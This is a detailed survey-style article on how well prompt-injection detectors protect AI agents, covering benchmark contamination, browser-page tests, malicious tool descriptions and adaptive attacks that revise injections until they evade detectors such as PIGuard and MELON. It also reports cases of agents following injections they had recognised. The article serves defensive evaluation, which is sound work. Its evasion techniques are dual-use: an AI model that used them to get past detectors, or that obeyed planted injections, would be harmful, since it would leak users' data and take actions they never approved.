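To find out why the rankings changed so much, Liu searched the two training sets he could check, PIGuard's and Horizon-Labs', for text from the benchmarks.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 whole emails, tables and programming answers from BIPIA, some containing attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's data, so PIGuard's developers had followed normal practice. But the test attacks come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document as the training attacks, so PIGuard's 95.1% measures how well it handles material similar to its training data.

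The tau-bench attacks come from InjecAgent. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only in short prompts that paired the attack with a generic task. On tau-bench, the same attacks appear inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. If it had learned to recognise the wording of an attack wherever it occurs, it should have done better on the 53 it was trained on.

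With only nine unfamiliar attacks, the small difference between these figures means little. The important result is that there was no large advantage. The field names, brackets and numbers around an attack also affect a classifier's score. PIGuard had learned to recognize attacks in short prompts, but evidently couldn't find the same sentences in a product record.

The Horizon-Labs detector's training data included five public collections of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack text in those collections, yet the detector still came first on both agent benchmarks. He concludes that a detector works on inputs that are similar in form to those it was trained on.

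That reading is reasonable, but two audits can't establish it for fifteen detectors. The search could detect only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrased attacks. Wolf Defender's training data is not public, and its documentation reports an evaluation on attacks taken from AgentDojo, so it is hard to know how new AgentDojo was to its developers. Prompt Guard 2 also does fairly well on tool outputs, although its documentation doesn't mention agent-style training data. Its success may have more to do with the wording of AgentDojo's attacks, which are explicit commands to the model, the kind Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to catch.

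### The goals that detectors miss

AgentDojo's attackers all want the agent to take an action. BIPIA's attackers have a wider range of goals, and Liu compared the detectors on five groups of these goals. The hardest group was task-irrelevant injections, which are instructions to do a harmless job unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these. The next best, the first version of Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

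The detectors failed on different attack goals. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant injections, which change how the model answers the user, for instance by reversing the text. It caught only 16% of the attacks in one of the two groups aimed at program code. The judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, caught 61% of that group but only 1% of the task-relevant injections.

The judge's question had focused on actions, which the attacks in the agent benchmarks did call for. On those benchmarks, Liu's two judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks. They did better than most of the older classifiers but worse than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, and each check required a model with seven or eight billion parameters. One judge used Llama 3.1, whose training data ends six months before AgentDojo came out, so it couldn't have memorised the attacks.

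An injection that makes an assistant write a poem does less damage than one that sends money, so for a banking agent the 82.2% on AgentDojo may be the more relevant figure. But the phishing emails that Barracuda analysed tried to change a summary, which needed no tool call, so a developer of a mail assistant can't treat injections that only change the assistant's text as harmless.

### How far the study can be trusted

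Liu's paper is a preprint by a single author, who used an AI assistant to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. He has published the code and scores, so other researchers can check the results. The tools are simulated, and real web pages and documents are longer and messier than AgentDojo's records. The results also don't cover commercial services.

Horizon-Labs' perfect score on tau-bench deserves particular caution. The 584 injected outputs repeat the same 62 attacks, and Liu put them all in product names, where an instruction to an AI assistant is out of place. The same instruction might be harder to spot in a customer review or a seller's message, and Liu accepts that another placement could favour different detectors.

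None of the attacks adapted to the detector, so Liu describes his detection rates as upper bounds.

### An earlier verdict on PIGuard

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* recommended PIGuard after testing it and several other detectors on BIPIA. PIGuard caught 96% of the injections in emails and 94% of those in tables, and it was the only detector to do well on both. Mozilla.ai meant to test detectors on tasks unlike those in their training, but Liu's search later showed that BIPIA was similar to tasks in PIGuard's training.

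The injected examples were emails or tables, but Mozilla.ai took the harmless ones from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts. A detector could have scored well just by telling prompts from documents.

PIGuard also raised false alarms on about a quarter of the harmless prompts in this test. Mozilla.ai reports a precision of 79% for emails, meaning that 79% of PIGuard's alarms were real. PIGuard caught about 10,800 of the 11,250 injected emails, so it must have raised about 13,670 alarms in all, including about 2,870 on the 11,248 harmless prompts. The article nevertheless describes PIGuard as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through.

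In Liu's test on BIPIA, the harmless texts were BIPIA's own clean documents, and PIGuard flagged only 0.2% of them at the default threshold. PIGuard caught nearly the same share of BIPIA injections in both evaluations, but the rates at which it flagged harmless text differed by a factor of more than 100.

Mozilla.ai's results also support Liu's point about format. Within a single benchmark, the detector Sentinel caught 82% of the injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables. ProtectAI v2 caught 58% and 4%, respectively.

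### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied the same weakness by training his own detectors. He gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, including injections as well as jailbreaks and other harmful requests. His detectors were probes on the activations of open language models, similar in principle to PIShield.

The usual method is to train on some texts from every dataset and test on others from the same datasets. With this method, a probe on Llama 3.1 reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.996. Fomin then left one whole dataset out of the training, tested the probe on it, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912. For three other models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

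A probe can do well on the usual test by recognising which dataset a text comes from. Several of the datasets contain only attacks and several contain only harmless texts, so a probe that recognises the Enron company's old emails, for example, can label them harmless without detecting whether they contain an attack. A classifier that Fomin trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. He doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, because the AUC hardly changed when he removed the ones he had identified. Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

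His results with existing detectors are consistent with Liu's. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Deepset caught nearly all of the injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Mozilla.ai had measured 100% recall for Deepset, and Liu left it out of his comparison because it flagged every software description he gave it.

Fomin also tried different prompts on a judge that used the same Llama 3.1 model as one of Liu's judges. It caught 11% of indirect injections with a basic prompt, 46% with three examples added, and 93% when told to act as a security analyst. The last prompt was useless in practice because the judge also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Liu tested only one prompt, so his results for judges reflect its wording as much as the models.

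Fomin's paper appeared at a workshop, and his own probe scores higher than most of the alternatives. The general finding doesn't depend on that comparison, because his probe's score falls when he leaves a dataset out.

### Malicious tool descriptions

Besides tool outputs, an agent reads each tool's name and description, which it needs before it can call the tool. The tool's publisher writes both. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *ContextLeak*, an attack published in August, by training a language model to write descriptions that lead an agent to choose the attacker's tool and hand over the user's request, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools.

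The descriptions present the tool as a sensible first step that needs complete information to work properly. They contain no command to ignore anything or to send data to a stranger. When an agent chose the tool and filled in the required details, the tool's own code could pass them to the attacker. In a test, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, picked the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases.

Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious descriptions and 200 ordinary ones. DataSentinel, PromptArmor, the first version of Prompt Guard, and MCPScan, a scanner made for agents' tools, each missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions. They raised false alarms on at most 2% of the ordinary ones.

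The training rewarded tool descriptions for fooling an agent but not for evading detectors, and the detectors still failed against them. This is probably because most detectors look for out-of-place instructions, and a tool description is supposed to tell the agent when and how to use the tool. Jia and colleagues didn't test Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, whose strong results come from a different kind of text.

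### Why there is no single figure for coverage

In Liu's study, PIGuard's coverage varied with the benchmark and the detection threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, it was 95.1% on BIPIA, 52.7% on tau-bench and 2.1% on AgentDojo. At the default threshold, its coverage on AgentDojo was 73.1%.

Averaging the AgentDojo and BIPIA results would require knowing how often an agent meets each kind of attack. If, for illustration, nine attacks in ten resembled AgentDojo's and one resembled BIPIA's, Horizon-Labs would catch about 78% and PIGuard about 11%. With the proportions reversed, Horizon-Labs would catch about 42% and PIGuard about 86%. The choice of detector therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and the field scans are too limited to show what that mix is.

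Even these averages overstate how well the detectors work, because Liu set a separate threshold for each test set. A company using one detector with one threshold couldn't get both figures. At the default threshold, PIGuard flags 0.2% of harmless texts on BIPIA and 20.0% on AgentDojo. Raising the threshold enough to make false alarms on bank records tolerable would also change what it catches in emails.

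A developer can measure false alarms without any attacks by replaying ordinary tasks and running the detector on the tool outputs. The share of injections caught is harder to measure. Any report of it has to include the kind of text tested, the attackers' goals, the false-positive rate and whatever is known about the detector's training data.

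## Tests on web pages: large models as detectors

Most of the tool outputs in Liu's tests were short records. Web pages are longer and contain many harmless instructions, such as "sign in" buttons. A large language model can read a whole page at once and may be better at telling which instructions are harmless. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well sixteen models, including several released in September 2026, detect prompt injections in web pages. The researchers work at Purdue and Rutgers universities and at Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet.

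### From browser traffic to paired pages

The pages come from a browser agent that people were using between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier built on a language model checked what the agent read, and 25 pattern rules searched for suspicious phrases. Chen and colleagues kept every page the classifier flagged, about 603,000, and up to 3,000 a day that matched a pattern rule. After removing duplicates, they had 1.09 million pages.

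They then asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, twice each, whether each page contained an instruction that tried to redirect an agent from its task. Only 58,036 pages (5.3%) got the four out of six votes needed to stay in. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, the votes would have confirmed only about a tenth of its alarms, which shows the base-rate problem in a working product.

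To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to replace the names, brands and prose on each page with invented ones, leaving the injection unchanged. Another model checked the results, and people inspected about a tenth of them. The researchers then made two copies of each rewritten page, one with the injection and one without.

The finished collection has 38,675 pairs. The injection came from a live website in 32,187 of them and from BrowseSafe, an earlier collection of synthetic attacks, in the other 6,488. Chen and colleagues trained their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 pairs and kept 9,175 for testing.

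The two pages in each pair have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, so a detector can't score well just by telling one kind of document from another, as it could in Mozilla.ai's test.

### What the judges caught

Each model received one page and a prompt describing prompt injection, and had to answer 1 for an attack or 0 for a safe page. It didn't see the user's task. Almost none of the models gave a score, so there was no threshold to adjust, and the researchers couldn't compare the models at the same false-positive rate (FPR). They ranked them by F1 instead. F1 combines the true-positive rate (TPR) with precision, the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection:

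F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

It reaches 100% only if the detector flags every injected page and nothing else.

The paper gives accuracy, the share of all pages that a model classified correctly, but not the TPR. Since half the pages contain an injection, accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless pages passed, so

TPR = 2 × accuracy − 100% + FPR.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, this gives 2 × 91.10 − 100 + 14.32, or about 96.5%. The last column of the table shows the results of this calculation for pages in HTML, the code websites are written in.

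| Detector | F1 | FPR | TPR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29% | 1.35% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55% | 14.32% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32% | 20.99% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22% | 25.32% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50% | 4.03% | 80.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90% | 66.92% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76% | 1.41% | 10.9% |

The figure for Opus 5.5 is approximate, because the model answered on only about 95% of pages.

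Most of the large models caught nearly every injection but also flagged many harmless pages. Opus 5.5 flagged pages less readily and missed one injection in five. BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters but had a higher F1 score than all of them. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented chip, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

Astra has a higher F1 than Opus 5.5, but this ranking depends on half the pages being attacks. If only one page in a thousand contained an injection, as in the earlier example, then among 100,000 pages Astra would catch 97 of the 100 injections and raise about 14,300 false alarms, while Opus 5.5 would catch 80 and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Opus 5.5 would then have the higher F1, although only 2% of its alarms would be real.

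These false-alarm rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary browsing, because most of the harmless pages are copies of pages that a classifier or a pattern rule had already flagged. For instance, a forum thread about attacks on AI assistants might still look suspicious after the researchers had removed the one working injection.

The prompt probably matters too, as it did for Fomin's judge. Chen and colleagues reused an excerpt from the BrowseSafe detection prompt, including the ellipsis where the original had been cut. While building the collection, they had used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the finished pairs, and dropped any pair whose clean page didn't pass as harmless. But in the test, the same model flagged a quarter of the remaining clean HTML pages.

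### How to count a refusal

Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, often refused to classify pages. On HTML, it refused 42% of the injected pages and 18% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore scored it twice, once on only the pages it classified and once counting every refusal as a flag.

A browser could also let through any page that its judge model won't classify, and the published figures are detailed enough to calculate the effect.

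| Treatment of refusals | TPR (calculated) | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.1% | 6.53% |
| Count them as flags | 94.3% | 23.57% |
| Let the page through | 52.3% | 5.3% (calculated) |

The first row overstates the model's performance because it leaves out the pages the model refused to judge, and a browser has to handle those pages too. If refusals count as flags, Fable 5.1 has about as many false alarms as Sonnet 5, and if they count as passes, it misses nearly half the attacks.

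An earlier paper, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused between 419 and 669 of 3,680 test pages, depending on its settings. The paper counted every refusal as a flag.

### The same page in other forms

Browser agents may read a page as HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), an accessibility tree (an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers), or a screenshot. Chen and colleagues provided every page in all four forms.

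Astra's results hardly changed across the three text forms. BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 fell from 98.29% on HTML to 93.26% on Markdown and 92.98% on the accessibility tree, with FPRs of 7.40% and 5.77% on the latter two, respectively. The researchers also tried a stricter threshold, chosen in advance on training pages. It kept the FPR to about 1% in each form, and the F1 scores imply that the detector then caught 97% of injections in HTML but only 83–84% in Markdown and the accessibility tree.

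The page's format also affected which attacks the detectors caught. In Markdown, the true positive rate fell by 4 points for attacks that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for attacks that assign it a new role, claim that it has a new tool, or change what it is supposed to prefer.

Still, the detectors' rankings on HTML and Markdown correlated at 0.79, whereas rankings on different collections in Liu's study correlated at 0.31 or less. The two studies tested different detectors, but the results suggest that changing the collection affects rankings much more than changing the page format.

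A developer could check several forms of a page and block it if the model flags any of them. With GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, this would raise the share of injections caught from 74% to 88%. The false alarms from each form would also add up.

Chen and colleagues tested only small or older models on screenshots, and these models found screenshots harder than text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results dropped the least, with an F1 of 78.70% and a false positive rate of 28.08% on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43% on its best text format to 37.53% on screenshots. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots reached an F1 of 93.32% with a false positive rate of 6.08%.

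The collection covers dozens of languages, but the paper reports no detection rates for them. About 89% of the injections are at least partly in English, and in a quarter of the pairs the injection and its page share no language. The best evidence on language comes from the synthetic pages in BrowseSafe, where Zhang and colleagues found that attacks in languages other than English were the hardest of eleven types to detect. Average accuracy across more than 20 models was 76.0% for these attacks, compared with 85.0% for the easiest type.

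### Injections that never entered the collection

An injection from a live site entered the test only if a classifier or a pattern rule flagged it and at least two of three large models then voted that it was an injection. The test leaves out injections that all of them missed, so the catch rates are too high by an unknown amount. GPT-5.5 has a particular advantage because it was both one of the voting models and one of the detectors tested.

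The wording of the injections is consistent with this kind of selection. About 96% are explicit commands, and only 398, or 1%, are in what the researchers call the stealth style, which avoids suspicious words and resembles the rest of the page. On BrowseSafe's pages, Zhang and colleagues had found an average accuracy of 84.9% for explicit attacks and 74.6% for stealthy ones. Stealthy injections may be rare, but the collection can't show this because its filters were more likely to miss them.

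*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) suggests what such filters might miss. It describes pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause, which in one version claims authority for a request. Neither contains the usual trigger phrases. The two generations of Prompt Guard had areas under the curve of 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails, where 0.5 is chance. Large models given the user's request might do better, but a collection first screened with such classifiers would contain few of these emails.

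These tests also contain little hidden text. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, but only about 8% of those in BrowseSafe++ are labeled as being in comments, hidden fields or similar places. Chen and colleagues required each injection to appear in all four forms, including the screenshot, and moved or discarded those that didn't.

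The collection's live injections include 651 from email and 5,342 from shared documents, two sources the field scans couldn't reach. Criminals may not have planted all of them, since security researchers also plant injections to test browsers.

### BrowseSafe-Guard's advantage

BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs made in the same way as the test pairs, while the large models had only a prompt. As with PIGuard, a high score on familiar material may not carry over to unfamiliar material. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that most of the models they compared with their earlier detector would match or beat it after similar training.

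They also tested that detector on unfamiliar material. Its F1 was 90.5% in the ordinary test, 93.5% on websites absent from its training data, 86.3% on new types of attack, and 78.8% when the injections were in new places on the page. Chen and colleagues report no such test for BrowseSafe-Guard. They recorded a date for every live injection, so they could have trained the detector on earlier attacks and tested it on later ones.

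The pairs may also contain a clue that real pages lack. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote almost all the prose on each page, but the injection kept its original words. A detector trained on thousands of these pairs could learn to detect passages that Haiku hadn't written. The test can't rule this out, because its pages have the same mix of rewritten prose and original injection.

*Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025) reports an outside test of the earlier detector in which 36% of the attacks passed as safe. The three work for Lasso, a company that sells protection for AI systems, and many of their attacks disguised the text with encodings. BrowseSafe++ contains only 17 encoded injections, two of them among the test pairs, so BrowseSafe-Guard's high score is almost no evidence of how well it detects such attacks.

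Perplexity has an interest in showing that a cheap detector can protect a browser, but it has also allowed some unflattering results to be published. Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack it. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

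### A test from outside Perplexity

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on pieces of web pages, such as comments, emails and pop-up text. Their strongest large-model detector for text was PromptArmor running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their results can't confirm the figures for current models. They have no stake in Perplexity's products, although some helped develop DataSentinel and PromptArmor, two of the detectors tested.

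The GPT-4o judge caught 40% to 96% of the injections in most groups that contained explicit instructions. It caught none of the 390 injections without explicit instructions, such as page elements designed to make an agent enter the user's personal details. When the researchers rewrote a set of planted comments by hand to remove the open commands but keep their purpose, the share the judge caught fell from 70% to 36%. This supports the suspicion that a test set made up mostly of explicit commands overstates how well detectors work.

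The judge caught only 1% of one group of explicit attacks, pop-ups whose instructions sat among other text. Given screenshots of the same attacks, GPT-4o caught 75% and falsely flagged 0.3% of harmless screenshots. Attacks that change how a page looks can therefore be easier to detect from a screenshot than from text.

False alarms were rare, at 0.1% of harmless text segments, but a page contains many segments. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that all their text detectors together wrongly flagged 2.48% of comments. They calculate that, with an average of 6.7 comments per page, the detectors would wrongly flag about 15.5% of pages. The GPT-4o judge wrongly flagged 0.25% of comments, which works out at about 1.7% of pages. Every large model in BrowseSafe++ had a higher false-alarm rate than that, so the high rates there are probably partly due to the choice of pages and the prompt.

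### Recognising an injection and still following it

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models that can identify an injection ignore it while working. They had fifteen of the models act as browser agents, each reading the Markdown version of an injected page and trying to complete a user's task. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the agent had followed the injection.

The agents followed injections in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had flagged the same page when asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, Fable 5.1 on 12.66%, GPT-5.5 on 1.97%, and Astra on 1.59%.

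The 74% is close to the models' average detection rate for injections in Markdown, which was a little over three-quarters by the same calculation as before. The models had therefore flagged the pages that later misled them about as often as any others. This comparison is rough because it pools very different models, but it gives no sign that being able to recognise an injection protected them from it.

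GPT-5.4 was also instructed to count any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, even a change of tone or a failed tool call. The agents had instructions to carry out every necessary step without asking for confirmation. In a separate test that required the attacker's whole goal to be met, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2.05% of tasks.

The gap makes some sense, because a classification prompt directs the model to look for an injection, while a task prompt is for producing a result and leaves the model to detect any injection unprompted. A developer could have the same model classify each page before the agent reads it. With Sonnet 5, this would stop nearly all the injections that the model would otherwise follow, but it would also block about one in five harmless Markdown pages.

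### Revising the injections after each failure

All the results so far are for fixed attacks, but Chen and colleagues also built a program that revises an injection until it works. For each of 1,024 tasks, the program placed the original injection on the page and ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with invented files, messages and private data. If the attack failed, one language model analysed the agent's response and another rewrote the injection. The program then reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 times.

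| Agent's model | Success with original injection | Success after revision | Success after revision, state-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
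| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The average after revision was 78.79% of tasks. A state-changing goal requires the agent to do something, such as altering a file or sending a message, while the other goals require only a particular answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at resisting state-changing goals, which usually do more harm. The test didn't include Astra, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

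After each failure, the program received the agent's response and information about which parts of the goal remained unmet, and it could restart from the same point. A criminal attacking one person's browser would usually lack this help, but could practise on a copy of the same product first.

In another test, BrowseSafe-Guard checked each page before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read it. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. It helped much less against revised injections, reducing the attack success rate from 78.91% to 60.35% after eight attempts and from 93.55% to 84.18% after 64. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded, 848 used a page that the detector had let through. Most of the other 14 presumably succeeded because the page was blocked, since some attacks aim only to disrupt the user's task.

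The detector also made the agent less useful when there was no attack. It flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

Successful attacks were often hard to notice from the result. In 182 of the 194 state-changing attacks that succeeded against the protected agent, the agent also completed the user's task.

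## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

People write fixed attacks before they have seen the defence. A detector's developer can look up the attacks in a benchmark, train on similar ones and choose a threshold that catches them. Outside the laboratory, the detector is already running when the attacker starts, and the attacker can change the wording until an injection gets past the detector. In the adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++*, a program attacked browser agents this way, using the agent's response to revise each failed injection.

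In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compare the problem with earlier research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier misidentifies them. Researchers in that field regularly used small variations on known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were ten years ago, because most either reuse old attack texts or run a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

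A fixed test can also make a detector look effective when the model itself is resisting the attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack's success rate will stay low with almost any detector added to that agent, even one that never recognises an injection.

### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

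The result of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker learns from each try. At a minimum, they learn whether the injection worked, for instance because money arrived in their account. If they can also read the detector's score, they can tell whether a change of wording brought a blocked injection closer to the threshold. If they have the model's parameters, which Nasr and colleagues call white-box access, they can calculate which changes to the text would alter the result. Anyone can get this access to a detector that can be downloaded.

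Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. MELON, one of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON concludes that the call came from an injection. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, an attack program succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON's method. After the researchers gave it MELON's paper and code, it wrote injections that took effect only in the original run, and succeeded in 95% of cases.

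A test can adapt its attacks to the model without adapting them to the detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tested detectors that read a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks on each of two models. The attacker revised some of these attacks, 53 for one model and 234 for the other, until the model obeyed them, but never received the detectors' scores. The revisions make the attacks more realistic, but the test doesn't show how well the detectors would work against someone trying to evade them.

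The number of tries and the attacker's skill both affect whether an attack succeeds. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Their attacker was a group of sixteen agents that tried out injections, shared notes and looked at each other's best results. The agents tried to make the target model carry out one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. The researchers switched off all defences outside the target model.

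With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the group broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of 100 scenarios within 150 tries, and in 90% within 320. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, the success rate was only 27% within 150 tries. A success rate measured with adaptive attacks therefore goes out of date as better attacking models appear, even if nobody changes the defence.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

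Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. Three add to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three retrain the model. Four are detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a closed service from Google. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, depend on a hidden instruction that the attacker is not supposed to know.

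All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them, keeps the best, and uses those to write the next ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's parameters to calculate which tokens to change. The researchers found this unreliable for text and used it against only one defence, which was for jailbreaks.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes attacks and receives a reward when they come close to working, so that it gradually gets better at writing them.
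- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of good attempts to work from.
- **People.** Contestants write the attacks by hand.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, and they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. They tested whether the defence could be broken at all, and did not address how much effort that should take.

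The attacks on the four detectors used evolutionary search on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel environments. After each try, the attacker saw the detector's score and verdict. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in up to 800 tries.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive, Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
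|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got past Prompt Guard, Protect AI and Model Armor in 90% of cases or more. Prompt Guard made almost no difference with any of the three models. (Protect AI's 81% with GPT-5 Mini is higher than the 75% without a detector, but the researchers left some attack goals out of the Protect AI test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

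PIGuard did best, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain resistant if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. In Liu's later test, PIGuard missed nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, which supports their doubt.

Most of the injections that got through read like office notices. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, such as logging a change or confirming a list. Much genuine office mail has the same form, so a detector that flags these injections will also flag many harmless messages. EchoLeak's email passed Microsoft's detector for a similar reason.

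An attacking model trained with reinforcement learning defeated DataSentinel. It had to make the target model do a different job, such as sorting spam when the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative, while the secret key still appeared in the detector's output. At first every attempt failed. Then the attacking model found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them, until the target did the attacker's job about as accurately as an undefended model would. The injections redefined the user's task instead of adding a second one.

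### The contest

More than 500 people took part in the human test, for prizes totalling $20,000. Each of the 40 challenges combined a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Contestants wrote a text for a tool to return, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks scored more points. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and the overall winner received $8,000.

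Contestants beat every challenge. They succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison overstates people's advantage, because hundreds of them could try a scenario and one success was enough, while the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

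The contest shows that people can get past the detectors, but its percentages don't measure how much the detectors help. With Prompt Guard in place, 23.8% of the texts submitted against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The result for Protect AI's detector appears similar. It's hard to see how a detector could make an agent easier to attack. The success rate depends on who submitted texts and how often, and the prize for brevity gave people a reason to keep resubmitting an attack that already worked. Contestants also faced each of these two detectors on only one combination of task and goal.

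### Which of these detectors are still current

Liu still used the three downloadable detectors (Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and the second version of Protect AI's classifier) as points of comparison in October 2026. The contest had already used Prompt Guard 2, which replaced Meta's original model in 2025. Model Armor is harder to date because Google can change a closed service without renaming it.

Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender have since overtaken them on the fixed attacks in Liu's agent benchmarks. Neither appears in *The Attacker Moves Second* or *AutoDojo*, so their lead is based on attacks that were not designed to evade them.

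### AutoDojo: a cheap attack with little information

Ma and colleagues designed their test around an attacker with far fewer resources. This attacker can place text where the agent will read it, such as in a bill or a hotel review, and can count how often the injection works. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user has asked for, and can't see the detector's score or the agent's reasoning.

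The attack program starts from published injections and ranks them by how often they succeed. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the ranking to infer what kind of defence might explain it, then writes a new injection. The program tests the new injection and adds it to the ranking. It goes through these steps six times for each of the attacker's goals and reports the best new injection. Testing the six rewrites takes more than six runs of the agent, because the program tries each one on every user request that would lead the agent to the injected text.

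The test covers ten defences, five models and six task suites. Three of the suites come from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer, more open-ended tasks. Only two of the models ran on all six suites. The next table shows, for AgentDojo's suites, the share of 389 attack cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Agent's model | No detector, adapted | PIGuard, fixed | PIGuard, adapted | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with PIGuard |
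|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 66.7% → 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 63.2% → 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 89.5% → 45.6% |
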